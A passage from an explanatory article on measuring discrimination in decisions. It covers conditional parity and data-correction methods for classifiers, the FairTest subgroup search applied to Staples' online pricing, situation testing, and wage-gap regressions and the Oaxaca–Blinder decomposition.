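An analyst could pool all of a programme's applicants instead of averaging the men's and women's rates. Medicine accepted 170 of 1,000 applicants, or 17%, and computer science accepted 430 of 1,000, or 43%. (Žliobaitė and colleagues print 440 and 44%, but 70 and 360 add up to 430, and the 2013 chapter has the correct figure.) With pooled rates, the explained part rises to 0.6 × 26 = 15.6 points, which leaves only 6.4 unexplained, even though women's acceptance rate was 10 points lower than men's in both programmes.

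The pooled rates give a smaller figure because they already contain the bias. Most applicants to medicine are women, so a bias against women lowers the programme's overall rate, in this case from 20% to 17%. Most applicants to computer science are men, so the bias raises that programme's rate from 40% to 43%. The bias makes medicine look more selective, and the pooled calculation treats the extra selectivity as a legitimate explanation. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore reject pooling. They warn that software built on the pooled rates would transfer the discrimination from sex to programme.

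The problem gets worse as the strata become more segregated. If 95% of the women applied to medicine and 95% of the men to computer science, with the same acceptance rates as in the table, the pooled method would leave only 1.9 points unexplained, while the plain average would still give 10.

However, the argument against pooling depends on whether the number of places is fixed. Under the bias model, everyone above the threshold gets in, so removing the bias can change the number of people each programme accepts. If medicine has exactly 170 places, it will fill them all with or without bias. A fair committee would accept 17% of the women and 17% of the men, and the raw disparity would fall from 22 points to 15.6. The pooled answer of 6.4 points then correctly measures how much of the disparity a fair committee could remove.

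Žliobaitė and colleagues say a fixed number is more reasonable when applications arrive together before a deadline, as in university admissions. They say a fixed threshold makes more sense for loans or salary levels, where cases arrive one at a time. The plain average therefore suits lending better than the researchers' own example of university admissions. Labour economists face a similar choice of reference when they decompose pay gaps.

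The plain average recovers the unbiased rate exactly if scores are evenly spread around the threshold, as in the researchers' simulations, but it can be well off otherwise. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, an unbiased committee would accept 5% of applicants, and bias raises men's scores and lowers women's by half a standard deviation. The committee would then accept 12.6% of men and 1.6% of women, which gives an average of 7.1% instead of 5%.

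### Why deleting sex from the data is not enough

Deleting the sex column from a classifier's training data is an obvious way to stop it from discriminating by sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues tested this on simulated applications from 10,000 men and 10,000 women, with test scores spread evenly from 1 to 100. Applicants got in if their adjusted score exceeded 70. In one version, the adjustment subtracted 10 points for choosing medicine and added 10 for choosing computer science, then subtracted 5 for women and added 5 for men. These numbers produce exactly the four acceptance rates in the table.

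The researchers varied the share of women who applied to medicine, moving the men's share in the opposite direction. They then trained a decision tree (a classifier built from a sequence of yes-or-no questions) using only programme and test score. When only bias affected admissions and both programmes were equally hard to enter, the tree still accepted men and women at different rates unless sex and programme were unrelated.

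The mechanism is clearest in an example where four fifths of medicine applicants are women and four fifths of computer science applicants are men. The programmes are equally hard to enter, but men need a score above 65 and women a score above 75. In medicine, most applicants who score from 66 to 75 are women the university rejected, so a decision tree that follows the majority rejects everyone in that range. In computer science, most are men the university accepted, so the tree accepts everyone in that range. The tree therefore accepts 25% of medicine applicants and 35% of computer science applicants, which amounts to 27% of the women and 33% of the men. Without bias, all four rates would be 30%.

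This tree treats men and women within each programme identically, so it satisfies conditional statistical parity. Žliobaitė and colleagues require a fair classifier to accept men and women in the same stratum at equal rates, and also require each stratum's rate to match the reference rate estimated from the historical data. The tree fails the second requirement because its rates of 25% and 35% differ from the reference rate of 30%.

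The researchers call the effect redlining, after the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) describes a related problem in causal terms as "induced discrimination", a change in the influence of features associated with the protected attribute.

A human committee could do the same thing deliberately. Kamiran and Žliobaitė imagine one that cannot see applicants' sex but knows that women prefer medicine. If it cut medicine's acceptance rate from 20% to 10% and raised computer science's from 40% to 50%, it would accept the same total number of applicants, but women's overall rate would fall from 24% to 18%. Kamiran and Žliobaitė also count the opposite change as discrimination against men, even if men still have the higher overall rate. That conclusion assumes that the university had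 divided its places fairly between the two programmes, which was also an open question at Berkeley.

The simulated data with both bias and unequal programmes also showed Simpson's paradox, because women had a higher overall acceptance rate than men when few women applied to medicine.

### Local massaging and local preferential sampling

Žliobaitė and colleagues propose two ways of correcting a classifier's training data. Both adapt earlier techniques that equalised acceptance rates across the whole data set. The new versions are "local" because they work on each stratum separately.

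Local massaging changes some of the recorded decisions:

1. Divide the data into strata by the explanatory attribute, such as programme.
2. Calculate each stratum's reference rate as the average of the men's and the women's acceptance rates.
3. Within each stratum, train a model that estimates each person's probability of acceptance, and rank the men and the women separately.
4. Change the highest-ranked rejected women to "accepted" until the women's rate reaches the reference rate.
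5. Change the lowest-ranked accepted men to "rejected" until the men's rate reaches it too.

The number of changes for each group is its size times the difference between its rate and the reference rate. For women in medicine, this is 800 × 5% = 40.

| | Accepted before | Decisions changed | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in medicine | 120 of 800 | 40 | 160 (20%) |
| Men in medicine | 50 of 200 | 10 | 40 (20%) |
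| Women in computer science | 70 of 200 | 10 | 80 (40%) |
| Men in computer science | 360 of 800 | 40 | 320 (40%) |

The procedure changes 100 of 2,000 decisions and leaves the total at 600 acceptances. The overall gap falls from 22 points to the 12 that are explained. The procedure changes the decisions closest to the boundary because, in the bias model, only those could have gone the other way. If the university had rejected some outstanding women, massaging could correct the acceptance rates and still leave those women recorded as rejected.

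Local preferential sampling does not alter any recorded decision, but it changes which people appear in the training data. In each stratum, it deletes the records of some rejected women who were closest to acceptance and duplicates those of accepted women who were closest to rejection. For men, it deletes borderline acceptances and duplicates borderline rejections. To raise the rate for women in medicine from 15% to 20%, it would have to delete the records of 40 rejected women and duplicate those of 40 accepted women.

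The published pseudocode halves these numbers. Deleting 20 women and duplicating 20 brings the rate only to 17.5%, and halving the numbers for the other groups too would leave a five-point gap in each programme. In the experiments, the unexplained difference fell to nearly zero on one of the two data sets, so the researchers' software probably used the full numbers.

Both techniques need data on people's sex to make their corrections. In the survey, Žliobaitė accepts using a protected attribute to train software, as long as the finished model does not need it to make decisions. Žliobaitė and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, ranking men and women separately and setting cut-offs to produce the reference rates. It performed worse with their decision trees, which do not produce smooth rankings. It would also fail the survey's condition, because the software would need an applicant's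 sex to choose the ranking.

### Tests on the Adult and Dutch census data

The main test used Adult, a public data set drawn from 1994 US census data and a standard benchmark in research on fair classifiers. The researchers took a sample of 15,696 people and trained decision trees to predict whether a person had a high or low income. They treated sex as the protected attribute and used each of the other attributes in turn as the explanatory one.

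Žliobaitė and colleagues motivate their method with a table showing average annual incomes of $10,900 for women and $30,400 for men, and average working weeks of 36.4 and 42.4 hours. The incomes are almost certainly mislabelled percentages. The Adult data set records only whether a person earned more than $50,000, so it cannot be used to calculate average incomes. In the full data set, 1,769 of 16,192 women (10.9%) and 9,918 of 32,650 men (30.4%) earned more than that. The figure for everyone, printed as $23,900, matches the overall share of 23.9%. The 2013 chapter repeats the table.

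The mistake does not affect the experiments, which use the high and low classes, but it does affect the argument that working hours justify the difference. The table does not give hourly pay. If its figures were in dollars, they would mean that women earned less than half as much per hour as men, which fewer hours could not explain. The experiments do find that working hours and age each explain some of the raw disparity.

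The attribute "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife", explains a large part of the disparity. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave it to lawyers to decide whether the attribute is legitimate, but observe that it clearly captures sex. If an attribute matched sex perfectly, all the men would be in one stratum and all the women in another. Each stratum's reference rate could then come only from the one sex in it, so the unexplained difference would be zero however large the raw disparity was. A high explained share can therefore be a reason to distrust an explanatory attribute.

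Race explained almost nothing, because men and women in the data have much the same racial mix. The researchers also list occupation among the attributes only weakly related to sex, but later in the paper they exclude it from another experiment because it is "exceptionally highly correlated" with sex. This contradiction matters because occupation is the closest thing in the data to job role.

A second data set, from the Dutch census of 2001, contains 60,420 people after the researchers removed minors, people with unknown professions and people in several mid-level professions. The outcome is whether a person works in a high-income or low-income profession, so profession cannot also be the explanatory attribute. Most other attributes are less closely related to sex than in the Adult data set, so they explain less of the disparity, although education, age and economic activity explain some.

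The researchers compared three approaches. Deleting sex from the data left an unexplained difference, especially in Adult. Making the overall rates equal removed the raw disparity in Adult but reversed the unexplained difference, most sharply when marital status or relationship was the explanatory attribute. It also reversed the unexplained difference in the Dutch data when education was the explanatory attribute. In the example of the two-programme university, a raw disparity of zero minus an explained part of 12 points leaves an unexplained difference of minus 12 points. If the difference in selectivity between the programmes stayed the same, women would have to be 12 points more likely than men to get into each.

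The local techniques reduced the unexplained difference in the Adult data to nearly zero, except for massaging with relationship as the explanatory attribute. They worked less well on the Dutch data. Žliobaitė and colleagues explain that they designed the techniques for data in which other attributes are strongly correlated with sex.

Accuracy fell by at most 5%, and Kamiran and Žliobaitė report that the local techniques were more accurate than the global ones. Some loss is unavoidable because the researchers measured accuracy against the original, uncorrected outcomes. In the university example, a classifier that reproduced every corrected decision would score 95% against the original ones.

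These tests are good evidence that the techniques can remove D_bad from a classifier's predictions, but much weaker evidence that they remove discrimination, because neither data set records who was discriminated against. The bias model also fits census data poorly. It describes a decision-maker who scores candidates and adjusts the scores by sex, whereas a person's income in the Adult data set reflects decisions by employers, schools, families and the person concerned. Working hours may themselves reflect discrimination, and if women had less work experience for reasons unrelated to discrimination, the unexplained difference would overstate discrimination.

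### Several explanatory attributes at once

An employer may want to justify pay by both working hours and experience. The simplest approach is to make every combination of values a separate stratum, but this soon leaves too few people in each to compare. Six attributes with four values each produce 4,096 combinations, so the Adult sample would average fewer than four people per combination.

Small strata cause a further problem for the plain average of men's and women's rates. Suppose a stratum has 200 women, 40 of whom were accepted, and one man, who was accepted. The average of 20% and 100% is 60%, so local massaging would relabel 80 rejected women as accepted because of a single man. The pooled rate would be 20.4%. This may be why massaging performed poorly with the relationship attribute in the Adult data, since a stratum of husbands or wives contains almost nobody of the other sex, though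 the researchers do not give a reason.

To get larger strata, the researchers used k-means clustering to group people in Adult who had similar attributes. They left out income, sex and the attributes most closely related to sex (relationship, marital status and occupation) so that the clusters would not simply separate men from women. With between 5 and 16 clusters, the global techniques again overcorrected, while the local ones removed the unexplained difference fairly accurately.

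Clustering solves the problem of small strata but makes it harder to nominate explanatory attributes. A court can consider whether working hours justify a difference in pay, but it would struggle to decide whether membership in cluster 7 does, because that cluster combines age, education, hours and several other attributes in proportions that an algorithm chose. People in the same cluster are only roughly alike, so a difference between them may still have a legitimate cause. Leaving out occupation reduces the risk of hiding discrimination but may put nurses and engineers in the same cluster.

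Propensity scores offer another way to combine attributes. Medical researchers use them to compare patients who had a similar chance of receiving a treatment. Žliobaitė's survey describes a 2013 study in which Calders and others applied the method to discrimination. They trained a logistic regression to estimate the probability that a person belongs to the protected group from the person's other attributes. They split these probabilities into five ranges, treated each range as a stratum, and measured the disparity within it. They did not combine the five results, but Žliobaitė suggests doing so with the formula for the unexplained difference.

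A woman and a man with the same score can differ in any single attribute, but if the model is good, women and men with the same score will have similar attributes on average. The method therefore needs only a few strata, however many attributes the model uses. But it has the same weakness as the attribute "relationship". If the model includes a near-copy of sex, almost all women will score near one and almost all men near zero, leaving hardly anyone to compare. Someone still has to decide which attributes the model may use, since a score built from every available attribute treats them all as legitimate.

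### Newer models under conditional parity

More recent work extends conditional parity from yes-or-no decisions to prices and other numerical predictions. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* requires groups to have the same average premium among people with the same permitted variables. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) requires the whole distribution of prices to be the same across groups for people with the same legitimate rating factors, as in the conditional parity of Ritov and colleagues, and describes this as the version in the major regulatory proposals. Among people with the same permitted variables, the first definition would allow an insurer to charge every man $1,000 while charging half the women $500 and the other half $1,500, but the second would not.

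*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* also considers a looser requirement, in which the ratio between two groups' price distributions must stay between a tolerance τ and 1/τ. If τ is 0.8, the ratio can range from 0.8 to 1.25. A strict version of this requirement must hold at every price and for every combination of rating factors. The paper concludes that this is generally untestable with finite data, because many combinations will include few or no customers from one of the groups. The framework also ties the controls to a list of rating factors specified in advance, so an insurer cannot search for a set of controls that makes its prices look fair.

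Several methods use optimal transport, which measures the distance between two distributions by how far one has to move to match the other. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) uses a nested version of this distance that accounts for both the conditioning variables and the predictions.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) groups people into strata that share a value of a conditioning variable, and within each stratum it uses the barycenter, a kind of average, of the groups' distributions of predictions. For a single numerical prediction such as pay, the barycenter averages the groups' values at each percentile. If the median predicted salary in a stratum is $40,000 for women and $50,000 for men, equal weights give both groups a median of $45,000. If women make up 80% of the stratum and the weights follow group size, both get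 $42,000. Žliobaitė and colleagues faced the same choice in 2011. Equal weights correspond to their plain average, and weights by group size correspond to the pooled rates they rejected.

Other researchers relax raw parity without using an explanatory attribute. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) studies an approximate version of the requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Such a tolerance avoids the dispute over which factors are legitimate, but it does not account for the reason for a disparity. With a 12-point tolerance, a university whose programmes treated men and women equally would pass with the 12-point gap from the two-programme example. So would a university whose only programme accepted 36% of men and 24% of equally qualified women.

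## Online prices at Staples: searching for disparities within subgroups

In the Berkeley and census cases, the analysts chose the strata first and then measured the disparities in them. A retailer checking its own prices may not know which subgroups to check, because a disparity might affect only customers in one state, or only older women there. Researchers have therefore written software that searches subgroups for disparities. The developers of one such tool, FairTest, tested it on a simulation of online prices at Staples, an American office supply chain.

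### How Staples set its online prices

In December 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that Staples' website showed customers different prices for the same product based on their location. Its journalists found this by simulating visits from many places, as Tow Center's *Price Discrimination in Online Commerce* explains. Customers within about 20 miles of a rival store such as Office Depot often got a discount. According to a passage quoted in mathbabe's *Staples.com rips off poor people; let's take control of our online personas* (2013), the Journal tested whether prices varied with local income, race, population and other factors. Distance to a rival's store had by far the strongest correlation with prices and appeared to explain more than 90% of the pattern.

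The discounts still went more often to richer areas. MacSurfer reports an average income of about $59,900 in the discounted zip codes and $48,700 in the higher-priced ones. The Journal called this an unintended side effect. VentureBeat attributes it to a lack of stores near less wealthy customers in both rural and urban areas. The 90% figure describes how Staples set its prices, and it is compatible with poorer customers paying more.

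IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data* reports that Staples and other companies told the Journal their prices reflected the cost of doing business in different places. It adds that the practice is legal, with exceptions such as race discrimination. The federal equal opportunity laws listed in *Big Data* (2016), a report by the US Federal Trade Commission, do not include income as a protected characteristic. The report also shows that companies disagree about whether distance is an acceptable factor. One found that employees who live close to work stay in their jobs longer, but another refused to use distance in hiring because neighbourhoods differ in their racial make-up.

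### Contextual and explanatory attributes

*FairTest*, by Tramèr and colleagues, sorts information about users into protected, explanatory and contextual attributes. In the Staples simulation, the researchers treated income as the protected attribute. Contextual attributes, such as state or profession, divide users into subgroups in which to look for disparities.

Contextual and explanatory attributes both split people into strata, but the software uses the strata differently. It examines each contextual subgroup separately and reports those with a larger disparity than the population around them. Reporting a disparity in California does not imply that living in California justifies it. For an explanatory attribute E, it averages the association within strata:

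conditional association = Σ P(E=e) × M(S; O | E=e)

S is the protected attribute, O is the outcome, and M is the chosen measure of association. This average excludes any disparity that arises because groups are spread differently over the strata. An explanatory attribute can therefore remove disparities from the report, and a contextual attribute can add them.

Suppose Staples gave the discount to everyone within 20 miles of a rival store and to nobody else. If distance to a rival is the explanatory attribute, with one stratum on each side of the 20-mile line, the conditional disparity is zero no matter where poor people live, just as it was for car insurers that set premiums by zip code. Staples could argue that this is correct because competition lowers prices. A consumer group could reply that the company had found a rule that charges poorer people more. Tramèr and colleagues leave that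 dispute to social norms, policy and law.

### How the search works

FairTest chooses a measure to suit the data. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, it can use the difference or the ratio between their rates. It uses correlation for numerical data such as age, and regression when a program can attach many different labels to a user. For the Staples prices, the researchers used mutual information, which also works with more than two categories:

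MI = Σ P(o, s) × ln [ P(o, s) / (P(o) × P(s)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of price o and income group s. If price and income are unrelated, the fraction equals 1 in every combination, so its logarithm is always 0 and the total is 0. FairTest divides the total by the entropy (a measure of variability) of price or of income, whichever is smaller, to get a score between 0 and 1.

The search then proceeds as follows:

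1. Split the users into a training half and a test half.
2. In the training half, try dividing the users by each contextual attribute. Categories such as state give one subgroup per value, and numbers such as age give two subgroups, on either side of a threshold.
3. Discard any division in which no subgroup has a stronger association than the undivided group.
4. Keep the division with the highest average association across its subgroups.
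5. Repeat within each subgroup, by default up to five levels deep and with at least 100 users in each.
6. Measure the association in each subgroup again in the test half, and drop those that are not significant after correcting for the number of tests.
7. Report a subgroup only if it has a stronger association than the larger groups that contain it.

The test half is necessary because the search picks subgroups that appear to have large disparities, and some of those disparities are due only to chance. Such disparities are unlikely to recur among the different users in the test half.

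In the Staples simulation, the search produced 224 subgroups. At the usual 5% level, chance alone could flag about 11 of them. FairTest therefore uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction. The smallest of the 224 p-values must be below 5% divided by 224, the next below 5% divided by 223, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. One hundred subgroups passed, and after the last step FairTest reported 21.

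### What the simulation found

Tramèr and colleagues used census statistics to generate 988,871 users and gave the low price to those within 20 miles of an Office Depot. The table shows how many users in the test half got the high price.

| | Income below $50,000 | Income of $50,000 or more | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 15,301 of 249,468 (6.1%) | 13,867 of 244,968 (5.7%) | 0.5 | 1.1 |
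| White Californians | 606 of 7,722 (7.8%) | 691 of 15,810 (4.4%) | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Black men in New York | 52 of 1,253 (4.2%) | 8 of 945 (0.8%) | 3.3 | 4.9 |

Nationally, 6% of each income group got the high price, to the nearest percent. Among white Californians, 8% of lower-income users and 4% of higher-income users got it. Among black men in New York, the figures were 4% and 1%. The national gap of half a point is statistically significant only because there were half a million users.

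Which subgroup is worse off depends on the measure. The difference between the rates is slightly larger in California, but the ratio is much larger in New York. Mutual information is about 0.01 for California and 0.05 for New York. FairTest still lists California first, because it ranks subgroups by the lower end of a confidence interval, and the interval is much wider for the smaller group in New York.

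These figures describe a simplified rule and don't show what Staples' customers paid. *Mixed Pricing in Online Marketplaces* (Seim and Sinkinson, 2016) analysed the Journal's data, which recorded the price of a stapler on 20 simulated visits from each of about 42,000 zip codes. Seim and Sinkinson found that the website chose between a high and a low price at random, with odds that varied by zip code. In about 35% of the zip codes they studied, the high price appeared on 5% to 15% of visits, and in about 23% it appeared on 65% to 75%. Customers near a rival's store were more likely to see the low price.

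Random pricing would weaken the disparities in the table. If users near a rival saw the high price on 10% of visits and everyone else on 70%, each difference would shrink by two fifths, and the one in California would fall from 3.5 points to 2.1. The simulation also leaves out OfficeMax, although being near one of its stores could bring a discount too. And a 20-mile rule can't explain the prices in New York City, where the Journal regularly saw higher prices in Manhattan, the Bronx and Staten Island but discounts in Brooklyn and Queens, even though rivals had stores nearby.

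The average extra cost is small. Seim and Sinkinson estimate that the two prices differ by roughly 10%. A difference of 3.5 points in the chance of paying the high price therefore costs lower-income users an average of about 35 cents per $100 spent, although anyone who gets the high price pays the full 10% more.

### Applications where conditioning changed the result

Tramèr and colleagues also applied FairTest to the Berkeley data. With department as the explanatory attribute, the difference between men and women was not significant overall.

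A film recommender trained on ratings from 6,040 users recommended films with higher average ratings to men and older people than to women and younger people. When the researchers controlled for whether the films a user had previously rated were above or below average, the difference between men and women was no longer significant, and the correlation with age fell from 0.10 to 0.04. They concluded that the recommendations reflected people's tastes. That is reasonable if people chose those earlier films freely, but if a recommender had steered women towards worse films, viewing history would be a tainted variable.

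The third case was a model that predicts how often patients will visit hospital in the coming year. Its errors were larger for older patients, with a correlation between age and error of 0.21 to 0.24. Among patients who had previously needed urgent care, the average error was 1.07 for those aged 61 to 99 and 0.33 for younger ones. The researchers suspected that older people's visits were harder to predict, so they used the model's confidence in each prediction as the explanatory attribute. The correlation fell to between 0.11 and 0.16 overall, and to between 0.04 and 0.09 among confident predictions.

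Low confidence helps explain the larger errors but doesn't make them acceptable, because an insurer that set premiums from these predictions would still misjudge older patients more often. The researchers suggest adjusting premiums automatically only when the model is confident, which would cover about half the patients. The insurer would then need to check whether the other half, presumably older on average, got a worse deal.

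### Earlier methods: rules and nearest neighbours

FairTest builds on earlier methods that search records of past decisions. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, looked for discriminatory rules, such as "if an applicant is unemployed and a foreign worker, the bank refuses the loan". Their measure, extended lift, compares the refusal rate under such a rule with the rate when the rule leaves out the protected attribute:

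extended lift = P(refused | unemployed, foreign) / P(refused | unemployed)

If a bank refused 50% of unemployed foreign workers and 20% of all unemployed applicants, the extended lift would be 2.5. An analyst sets a threshold and examines the rules whose extended lift exceeds it. Unemployment is a contextual attribute here because it shows where to look for a disparity.

The same researchers extended the method to indirect discrimination in *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010). For example, a bank's records may contain zip codes but not race. If the bank refuses most applicants from one zip code, and census data show that most people there are black, the two facts together may reveal a racial disparity. Another of their systems, described in *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination* (2010), also models the arguments a defendant could make against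 an allegation.

A search of this kind can produce a huge number of rules, and investigators have time to examine only those at the top of the list. In *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, Pedreschi and colleagues therefore study the measures used to rank the rules, including differences and ratios. The choice of measure can change the order, as it did for California and New York in the table above.

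The number of candidate subgroups also grows quickly with the number of attributes. When Tramèr and colleagues expanded the Adult census data to 15 contextual attributes, about 84,000 subgroups had at least 100 people and were defined by at most five attributes. With 40 attributes, there were more than 200 million. FairTest found disparities of similar size while examining between a quarter and an eighth as many candidates as the older approach. But they compared FairTest with random samples of the candidates, so the experiment does not show that it finds the worst subgroup.

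In 2011, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini started instead from the individual complainant. They adapted situation testing, a legal method that compares pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute, as in field experiments with matched job applicants. When a bank has refused a woman, their software finds the k women and the k men in the records who are most similar to her, and flags her case if the bank refused many more of the women than of the men.

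Suppose k is 8 and the bank refused six of the eight women but only two of the eight men. The difference is 50 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. A larger k makes the comparison more reliable but includes people who are less similar to the complainant.

Someone must also define "similar". *From Laws to Algorithms* (2024) explains that such methods measure similarity across all the explanatory attributes. Anyone who includes income therefore accepts it as a legitimate reason for different treatment. Lenders and Calders have since developed an algorithm that learns from data how much weight to give each attribute, but weights learned from past decisions cannot show whether an attribute is legitimate. *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, by Zhang, Wu and Wu, instead uses causal inference to find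 similar people.

### Chance findings, small subgroups and convenient subgroups

To check FairTest against known answers, Tramèr and colleagues generated about a million users, gave each a random yes-or-no result, and planted disparities by income in ten subgroups. FairTest reliably found large disparities in subgroups of a few hundred people, and it also found gaps as small as five points in bigger subgroups. It often missed small disparities in small subgroups, but it never reported a disparity that the researchers had not planted.

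The search misses these disparities because it guards against chance findings. In a subgroup with 100 lower-income and 100 higher-income users in the test half, where about half of everyone gets the high price, a gap of about 14 points would be significant if this were the only test. To be the first of 224 to pass the Holm-Bonferroni correction, the gap would have to be about 26 points. A company therefore can't treat a subgroup's absence from the report as evidence that it treats people in that subgroup equally.

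Even a significant finding can be imprecise. The racial disparity that FairTest ranked highest in the Adult data was among federal employees aged 42 or younger who worked at most 55 hours a week. Six of the 68 black employees (9%) had high incomes, compared with 91 of the 244 white employees (37%). Across the whole test half of the data, the figures were 12% and 25%. Because the subgroup included only 68 black employees, their true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 18%. The cut-offs of 42 years and 55 hours also came from the search, and nothing suggests that federal employers treat people differently at 43.

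The search can also miss large disparities, because it splits users by one attribute at a time. Suppose lower-income users pay more than others in northern cities and the southern countryside, and less by the same amount in southern cities and the northern countryside. If the four groups are the same size, the disparities cancel out when users are divided only by region or only into city and countryside, so the search would stop before it reached any of the four groups.

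Analysts may also pick subgroups to suit a conclusion. *FairTest* gives the extreme example of a group made up only of high-income women and low-income men, in which sex predicts income perfectly. FairTest rules out such groups by defining subgroups only through contextual attributes. It also makes analysts say in advance how many investigations they will run, and gives each one a separate part of the test data. This prevents them from trying one explanation after another on the same people until one works, but it leaves less data for each test. When the researchers planned for three investigations of the Staples prices instead of one, FairTest reported 13 subgroups instead of 21, although the worst-affected subgroup was the same.

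A company can still choose settings that suit it. Staples could have left state off the list of contextual attributes, raised the minimum size of a subgroup, or made distance to a rival store the explanatory attribute. A critic of Staples could try different lists until a subgroup with a shocking disparity appeared. Tramèr and colleagues designed the tool for honest developers and do not claim that it can catch dishonest ones. If an outside body fixed the attributes and settings before anyone saw the prices, neither side could adjust them to get the result it wanted.

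### Recent work on comparisons and personalised prices

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) changes which people the software compares with a complainant. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns $40,000, and a causal model estimates that she would have earned $50,000 as a man. Ordinary situation testing compares her with men who earn about $40,000. The paper's method compares women like her with men who earn about $50,000, so it accounts for the estimated effect of her gender on her income. The 2025 version extends the method from a single protected attribute to several.

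In an earlier version (2023), Alvarez and Ruggieri's method found more cases of possible discrimination than ordinary situation testing did. That alone does not make it more accurate, because a causal model that exaggerated the effect of sex on income would also produce more cases. The bank could also object to the comparison, since it may have had no part in the pay gap and may care only whether the applicant can repay the loan. The method holds the bank responsible for a disadvantage that began elsewhere, which ordinary situation testing leaves out.

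Pricing has also become more personal since the Staples case. In January 2025 the FTC published preliminary findings from six companies involved in "surveillance pricing", including Mastercard and McKinsey. The Record's *'Surveillance pricing' means higher costs for consumers, preliminary FTC report says* lists location, demographics, shopping habits and mouse movements among the data that businesses use. With so many inputs, identifying which factor explains a price is much harder than it was when distance to a rival accounted for most of the pattern.

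New York now requires companies to disclose such pricing to residents, but there is no equivalent federal law, according to Straight Arrow's *How companies are using AI to set individual prices*. A tool like FairTest needs each customer's price together with their race, income or other protected attribute, and a notice on a website does not give outside auditors that data. Auditors can still simulate visits, as the Journal did, but invented customers may not reproduce the links between income, location and behaviour that lead real customers to pay different prices.

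## Pay at Uber and Oracle: which job variables may be controlled for

When employees sue over pay, the dispute is mostly about whom to compare, since both sides usually work from the employer's payroll records and seldom disagree about what people earned. An employee may want a comparison with everyone who has her education and experience, while the employer prefers one with people who share her job title and level. Court cases against Oracle and Google depended largely on this choice. A related problem arises at Uber, where men earn more per hour even though the formula that sets drivers' pay ignores gender.

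### Wage regressions

Economists usually compare pay with a wage regression, an equation that estimates how much each factor adds to pay while holding the others fixed. A simple version is

ln(pay) = α + β × woman + γ₁ × experience + γ₂ × performance + error

"Woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The logarithm turns differences into approximate percentages, so a β of −0.08 means that women earn about 8% less than men with the same experience and performance. Every factor other than sex acts as an explanatory attribute, and β is the conditional disparity.

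A regression avoids the problem of small strata because it can compare a woman who has six years' experience with men who have five or eight, even if no man has exactly six. To do this, it assumes that each factor affects everyone's pay in the same way, for instance that a year of experience adds the same percentage for an accountant as for an engineer. If few men even roughly resemble the women, the result depends mostly on that assumption.

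Henry Farber, an economist working for women who sued Microsoft, added controls in stages. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington recorded his results in *Moussouris v. Microsoft Corp* (2018):

| Controls | How much less women earned |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| Experience, age, year and location | 7.4% |
| The same, plus performance reviews and type of work | 6.3% |
| The same, plus job title | 2.8% |

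Controlling for job title narrows the gap by 3.5 points, more than all the other controls combined. Whether women at Microsoft earned 6% or 3% less than comparable men therefore depends mainly on whether title should be controlled for. Chance does not plausibly explain either gap, since even the smaller one is about 22 times its standard error, and courts commonly look for two times.

### The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

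Labour economists often want to know how much of a raw gap each factor accounts for. The standard method takes its name from Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who published it separately in 1973. The analyst fits one regression to the men and another to the women. With experience as the only factor, this gives

men's average pay = a_m + b_m × X_m

women's average pay = a_f + b_f × X_f

where a is starting pay, b is the amount that each year of experience adds, and X is the group's average experience. Subtracting one line from the other and rearranging splits the gap in two:

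gap = b_m × (X_m − X_f) + [(a_m − a_f) + (b_m − b_f) × X_f]

The part before the square brackets is the explained part, which arises because men have more experience. The part inside the brackets is the unexplained part, which arises because men and women with the same experience earn different amounts.

Suppose men at a made-up company start at $50,000, get raises of $2,000 a year and have ten years' experience on average. Women start at $48,000, get raises of $1,500 a year and average six years. Men earn $70,000 on average and women $57,000, a gap of $13,000. Men's four extra years of experience explain 4 × $2,000 = $8,000 of it. The other $5,000 comes from women's lower starting pay ($2,000) and smaller raises (6 × $500 = $3,000).

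The split between explained and unexplained pay depends on whose pay scale the analyst uses to value the four years. At the women's rate of $1,500 a year, the four years explain only $6,000 of the gap and leave $7,000 unexplained. On that scale, the men would earn $63,000, or $7,000 less than they do. On the men's scale, the women would earn $62,000, or $5,000 more than they do, which leaves $5,000 unexplained. Both answers are arithmetically correct.

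### Why the unexplained part does not measure discrimination

The unexplained part of the pay gap includes the effect of everything the analyst left out. Suppose a technical certificate adds $8,000 to anyone's pay in the same company, and 40% of men but 15% of women hold one at every level of experience. The certificate then accounts for 25% × $8,000 = $2,000 of the $5,000 that looked unexplained. This is omitted-variable bias, and its size equals the missing factor's effect on pay multiplied by how much men and women differ in that factor once the other controls are in place.

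A lawsuit against the accounting firm KPMG shows how much this can matter. The plaintiffs' expert compared employees within broad functions, such as tax, and found a gap. KPMG showed that the employees' service lines and cost centres largely explained it, as Grundy, Mantoan and colleagues (2023) report in *Expert Witness Considerations in EEO Class and Representative Actions*. (They are lawyers at the firm that represented Oracle, and they write from the employer's side.)

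Poor measurement has a similar effect. Payroll records rarely contain a person's full work history, so analysts may use age instead. If more women than men have taken years out of work, age overstates women's experience and the regression attributes the resulting difference in pay to sex.

Other errors make the unexplained part of the pay gap too small. The women in the example average six years' experience, and if the company had dismissed women first in past layoffs, that discrimination would have caused some of the "explained" $8,000. Gaps that favor men in one division and women in another can also cancel out, as they can between university departments. An unexplained gap is therefore a reason to look further, but it may be much larger or smaller than the amount of discrimination, and a gap of zero does not rule out discrimination.

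### Uber: a gap with nothing left unexplained

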